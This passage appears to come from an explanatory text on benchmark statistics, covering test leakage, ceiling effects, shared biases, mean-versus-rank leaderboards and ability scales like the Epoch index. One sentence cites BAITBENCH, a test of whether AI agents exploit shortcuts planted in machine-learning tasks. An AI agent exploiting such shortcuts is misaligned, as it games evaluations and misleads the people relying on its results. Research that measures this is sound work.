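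Embedding benchmarks also contain near-duplicate tasks. *MTEB-BR* (2026) ran 93 models on 22 Brazilian Portuguese tasks and compared the model rankings across tasks. The rankings on a retrieval task and a reranking task built from the same source, Quati, had a correlation of 0.97, while those on the clustering tasks agreed least with the rest. Adding another reranking task would therefore mostly give retrieval more weight, while adding a clustering task would be more likely to change the overall order of the models.

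Changes in evaluation setup can affect rankings as much as the choice of tasks. *RankShift* (2026) cites one study in which up to 32% of pairs of methods swapped places when the evaluation protocol changed, and another in which, on every safety benchmark tested, the configuration alone could change which of two models looked safer.

Close rankings are fragile because the average gain depends on which tasks are included, and it changes more when the gain varies more between tasks. Another reasonable mix of tasks can reverse a lead that is small compared with that variation, while a lead that is large on nearly every task will survive almost any choice. A team can check how stable a lead is by calculating the range of average gains over all subsets of a given size, using an ordinary table of results.

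### Leaked and reused test items

A model trained on the test questions can answer them from memory. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents exploit shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, reviews how this happens. Training and test data may share a source, or training items may be close copies of test items, including paraphrases that a search for matching text misses. Even if no test item leaks, developers who check every change against the same test set gradually fit their model to it.

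Some teams now check in detail whether test items have leaked into their training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared its 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and items with similar meanings. Such a check covers only the data a team examines, so it can't find test items that the underlying model saw in an earlier stage of training.

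Training on data that merely resembles the test can also produce a gain that carries over little to other tasks. Singh and colleagues trained a model on mixtures with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the share from 0 to 70% increased its win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts, but brought limited benefits on other tasks. Chatbot Arena's operators object that a language model judges ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show what human voters would prefer. It still shows that a large gain can be mostly limited to one kind of test.

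New test data provides the most direct check. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) trained models for seven NLP tasks and tested them on held-out parts of the original data and on new samples from similar sources. The models performed worse on the new samples in all seven tasks. When detecting whether two neighboring words had been swapped, BERT made 81% fewer errors than random guessing on the original data and 45% fewer on new books.

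One gain became a loss on articles from a different source. Adding a layer that considers a whole sequence of tags together improved a part-of-speech tagger from 0.952 to 0.962 on the original news articles. On articles from another news agency, the tagger scored 0.927 with the layer and 0.930 without it, a significant difference. Testing on more random splits of the original articles would still have favored the layer, because every split comes from the same source.

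### Nearly solved tests

Leaks and selection usually make gains look too large, but gains can also look too small when the baseline is already close to the maximum score. If the baseline answers 98% of questions correctly, no model can gain more than two points.

The log-odds of a correct answer show how strong this effect is. These are the gains from the same improvement, a rise of 0.5 in log-odds, on three tests with equal numbers of questions. The last column uses Wang's rule of thumb for the variance of a gain:

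| Baseline's accuracy | Treatment's accuracy | Gain in points | Fixed-effect weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62.2% | 12.2 | 1 |
| 90% | 93.7% | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| 98% | 98.8% | 0.8 | 12.8 |

The plain average gain is 5.6 points, but the fixed-effect average is 2.0. Scores near 100% vary little from question to question, so the gain on the nearly solved test is the most precise in points and gets the most weight in the fixed-effect average. But that gain is a poor measure of the improvement in ability. Pooling log odds ratios avoids the problem, because the gain is then the same on all three tests and the hardest test gets the most weight.

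*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses the same principle to shorten benchmarks. Under a standard model of test scores, the information a task provides about ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. This information is highest when $p$ is 50%, half the maximum at about 15% and 85%, and 8% of the maximum at 98%. The paper therefore keeps only the tasks on which 30% to 70% of attempts succeed.

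Benchmark scores tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Average gains on an old suite can therefore shrink even while models improve as fast as before. Researchers can prevent this by choosing a suite on which the baseline scores well below the ceiling, but they should not use the gains to make that choice.

### A bias that every dataset shares

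Averaging removes errors that differ from dataset to dataset. Suppose the measured gain on dataset $i$ is

$$Y_i = \theta_i + B + b_i + e_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the true gain, $B$ is a bias that all datasets share, $b_i$ is a further bias that varies around zero, and $e_i$ is sampling error. As the number of datasets grows, the averages of $b_i$ and $e_i$ approach zero, and the estimate approaches the average true gain plus $B$. As with weak baselines, the shared bias doesn't affect $Q$, $I^2$ or the width of the interval.

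Suppose a baseline and a treatment model would each answer 70% of new questions correctly. In every test, however, 10% of the questions were in the treatment model's training data, and it gets all of those right. Its measured accuracy is 73%, a false gain of three points. When ten tests of 1,000 questions each are pooled, the average gain has a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the false gain is more than six standard errors above zero and looks certain.

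An analyst can look for a shared bias only by adding datasets that don't share it, such as tests that appeared after the treatment's training ended. Suppose the average gain is 0.040 on eight old datasets and 0.010 on four new ones. If gains typically vary by 0.025 between datasets, the difference of 0.030 has a standard error of 0.015, so it is barely significant. The new tests may also be harder or cover different subjects, which could explain the smaller gain. Private test questions written to match the old ones avoid that problem, but they cost more.

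### Mean scores and ranks

Leaderboards rank many models, and average gain is only one way to rank them. Ranking by mean score gives the same order as ranking by average gain over a common baseline. The difference between two models' mean scores shows how many points better one is on average, assuming a point is worth the same on every task.

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, argue that averaging scores across tasks is often misleading because tasks use different metrics, and the task with the widest range of scores can decide the result. They propose ranking the models on each task and combining the ranks. The ideal combination, the Kemeny consensus, is the order that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the separate rankings. It can be very slow to compute, so they approximate it with a Borda count, which adds up each model's ranks.

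Ranking systems by mean score and by Borda count usually gives the same broad order. For 105 systems on GLUE, the two rankings had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.92 and the same three systems at the top. But on XTREME, a multilingual benchmark, the system ranked third by mean score was sixth by Borda count.

In simulations with 20 systems and 20 tasks, reversing the true order on as few as two tasks was enough to ruin the ranking by means, while the most robust rank-based method tolerated about ten. The simulations exaggerate this difference because neighboring systems differ by 1 point on the reversed tasks but by only $\varphi$ on many of the others, so each reversed task counts for more in the mean. The order of the means reverses when more than $20\varphi/(1+\varphi)$ tasks are reversed. This threshold is about two when $\varphi$ is 0.1, but ten when $\varphi$ is 1 and all the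 tasks have the same scale.

*MMTEB* (2025), the multilingual expansion of the MTEB embedding benchmark, ranks models by Borda count and also reports mean scores. The two measures can order the top models differently. CodeSOTA's *MTEB evidence for choosing embeddings* (2026) reproduces a table from November 2025 in which the second-place model has a mean score of 69.46 and the third-place model has 70.58.

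#### A case in which the mean and the ranks disagree

*The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026) compares general language models with dedicated embedding models. These are the scores of its top three models in each category of task, with ranks among the three in parentheses:

| Category | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Octen-8B | Qwen3-E-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 85.2 (3) | 90.1 (1.5) | 90.1 (1.5) |
| Clustering | 66.6 (1) | 65.1 (3) | 65.9 (2) |
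| Sentence similarity | 88.5 (2.5) | 88.7 (1) | 88.5 (2.5) |
| Pair classification | 83.2 (3) | 86.1 (2) | 86.5 (1) |
| Retrieval | 64.5 (1) | 56.0 (2) | 54.2 (3) |
| Mean | 77.6 | 77.2 | 77.0 |
| Mean rank | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Gemini is first by mean score and last by mean rank. It leads Octen by 8.5 points in retrieval, which outweighs its losses in three other categories, but mean rank doesn't account for the size of that lead. The lead matters to someone building a search engine, while someone who expects an unknown mixture of small tasks might prefer the model that wins more often. With only five categories, Gemini's average gain of 0.4 points over Octen has an interval from about −6 to 7, so the table doesn't show which model would do better on a new category.

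Ranks also depend on which other models are included. Between Gemini and Octen alone, Octen wins three categories to two. Adding Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from the same table reverses the order, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranks summing to 9 and Octen's to 10, although neither model's scores have changed. In clustering and retrieval, where Octen trails Gemini, the added models fall between the two and so worsen only Octen's rank. Adding other models can't change the pooled gain between two models.

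Ranks are less sensitive than mean scores to changes in the scale of the scores. Tateno compared reduced versions of 18 multilingual MTEB tasks with the originals. Mean scores for 24 models were about 7 points lower on the reduced versions, but 18 of the models stayed within one place of their original rank.

### Ability scales

Means and ranks both require models to have run on the same tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid this by estimating an ability $C_m$ for each model and a difficulty $D_b$ for each benchmark:

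$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Enough models share benchmarks to link those that don't.

This scale corrects for ceilings. Its zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of working out what a pronoun refers to, and WinoGrande's slope is 1. GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the equation predicts that they score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a gain of 10 points. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.1, they would score 38% and 63%, a gain of 26 points.

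A single number can't show that a model is strong in one area and weak in another. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) needed six factors to describe the MTEB leaderboard. The number also depends on which benchmarks are included. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight, because they fit average scores rather than individual answers.

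Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To limit the effect of selective reporting, Epoch requires at least four benchmark results per model and includes its own tests, which it reports whatever the outcome. Epoch acknowledges that developers can still optimize for particular benchmarks, which would make their models look more capable than they are.

#### Has the field advanced?

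A series of gains over weak baselines can't show progress, because the papers may all beat the same old system without beating one another. A common scale allows each new model to be compared with the best earlier one. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that the Epoch index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI gives o1-mini, from September 2024, a score of 137, with a 90% interval from 133 to 138. OpenAI's o3, released seven months later, scores 147, with an interval from 145 to 149. Since the first reasoning models appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training.

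Models have improved a great deal, but whether their progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the unit used to measure it. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units of ability a year, in a straight line. They also relate ability to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long people need for them. In that unit, the same progress is exponential, and task length doubles about every four months by their formula (the main text says five).

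The rise doesn't depend on one choice of benchmarks. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the Epoch index with an index built from different benchmarks, for 118 model versions, and found a correlation of 0.95. On the 93 versions used for its main comparison, with data up to October 2026, the best score rose by 1.16 standard deviations a year on the Epoch index and 1.24 on the other. A correlation of 0.95 leaves differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, or roughly three months of progress at that rate, so the two indexes can easily rank models released close together differently.

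The biases in this section are also small compared with recent progress. The winner among 20 equally good entries gained about two points by luck, and the leak of a tenth of the questions added three. On a benchmark of medium difficulty with WinoGrande's slope, a year of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured adds about 14 points.
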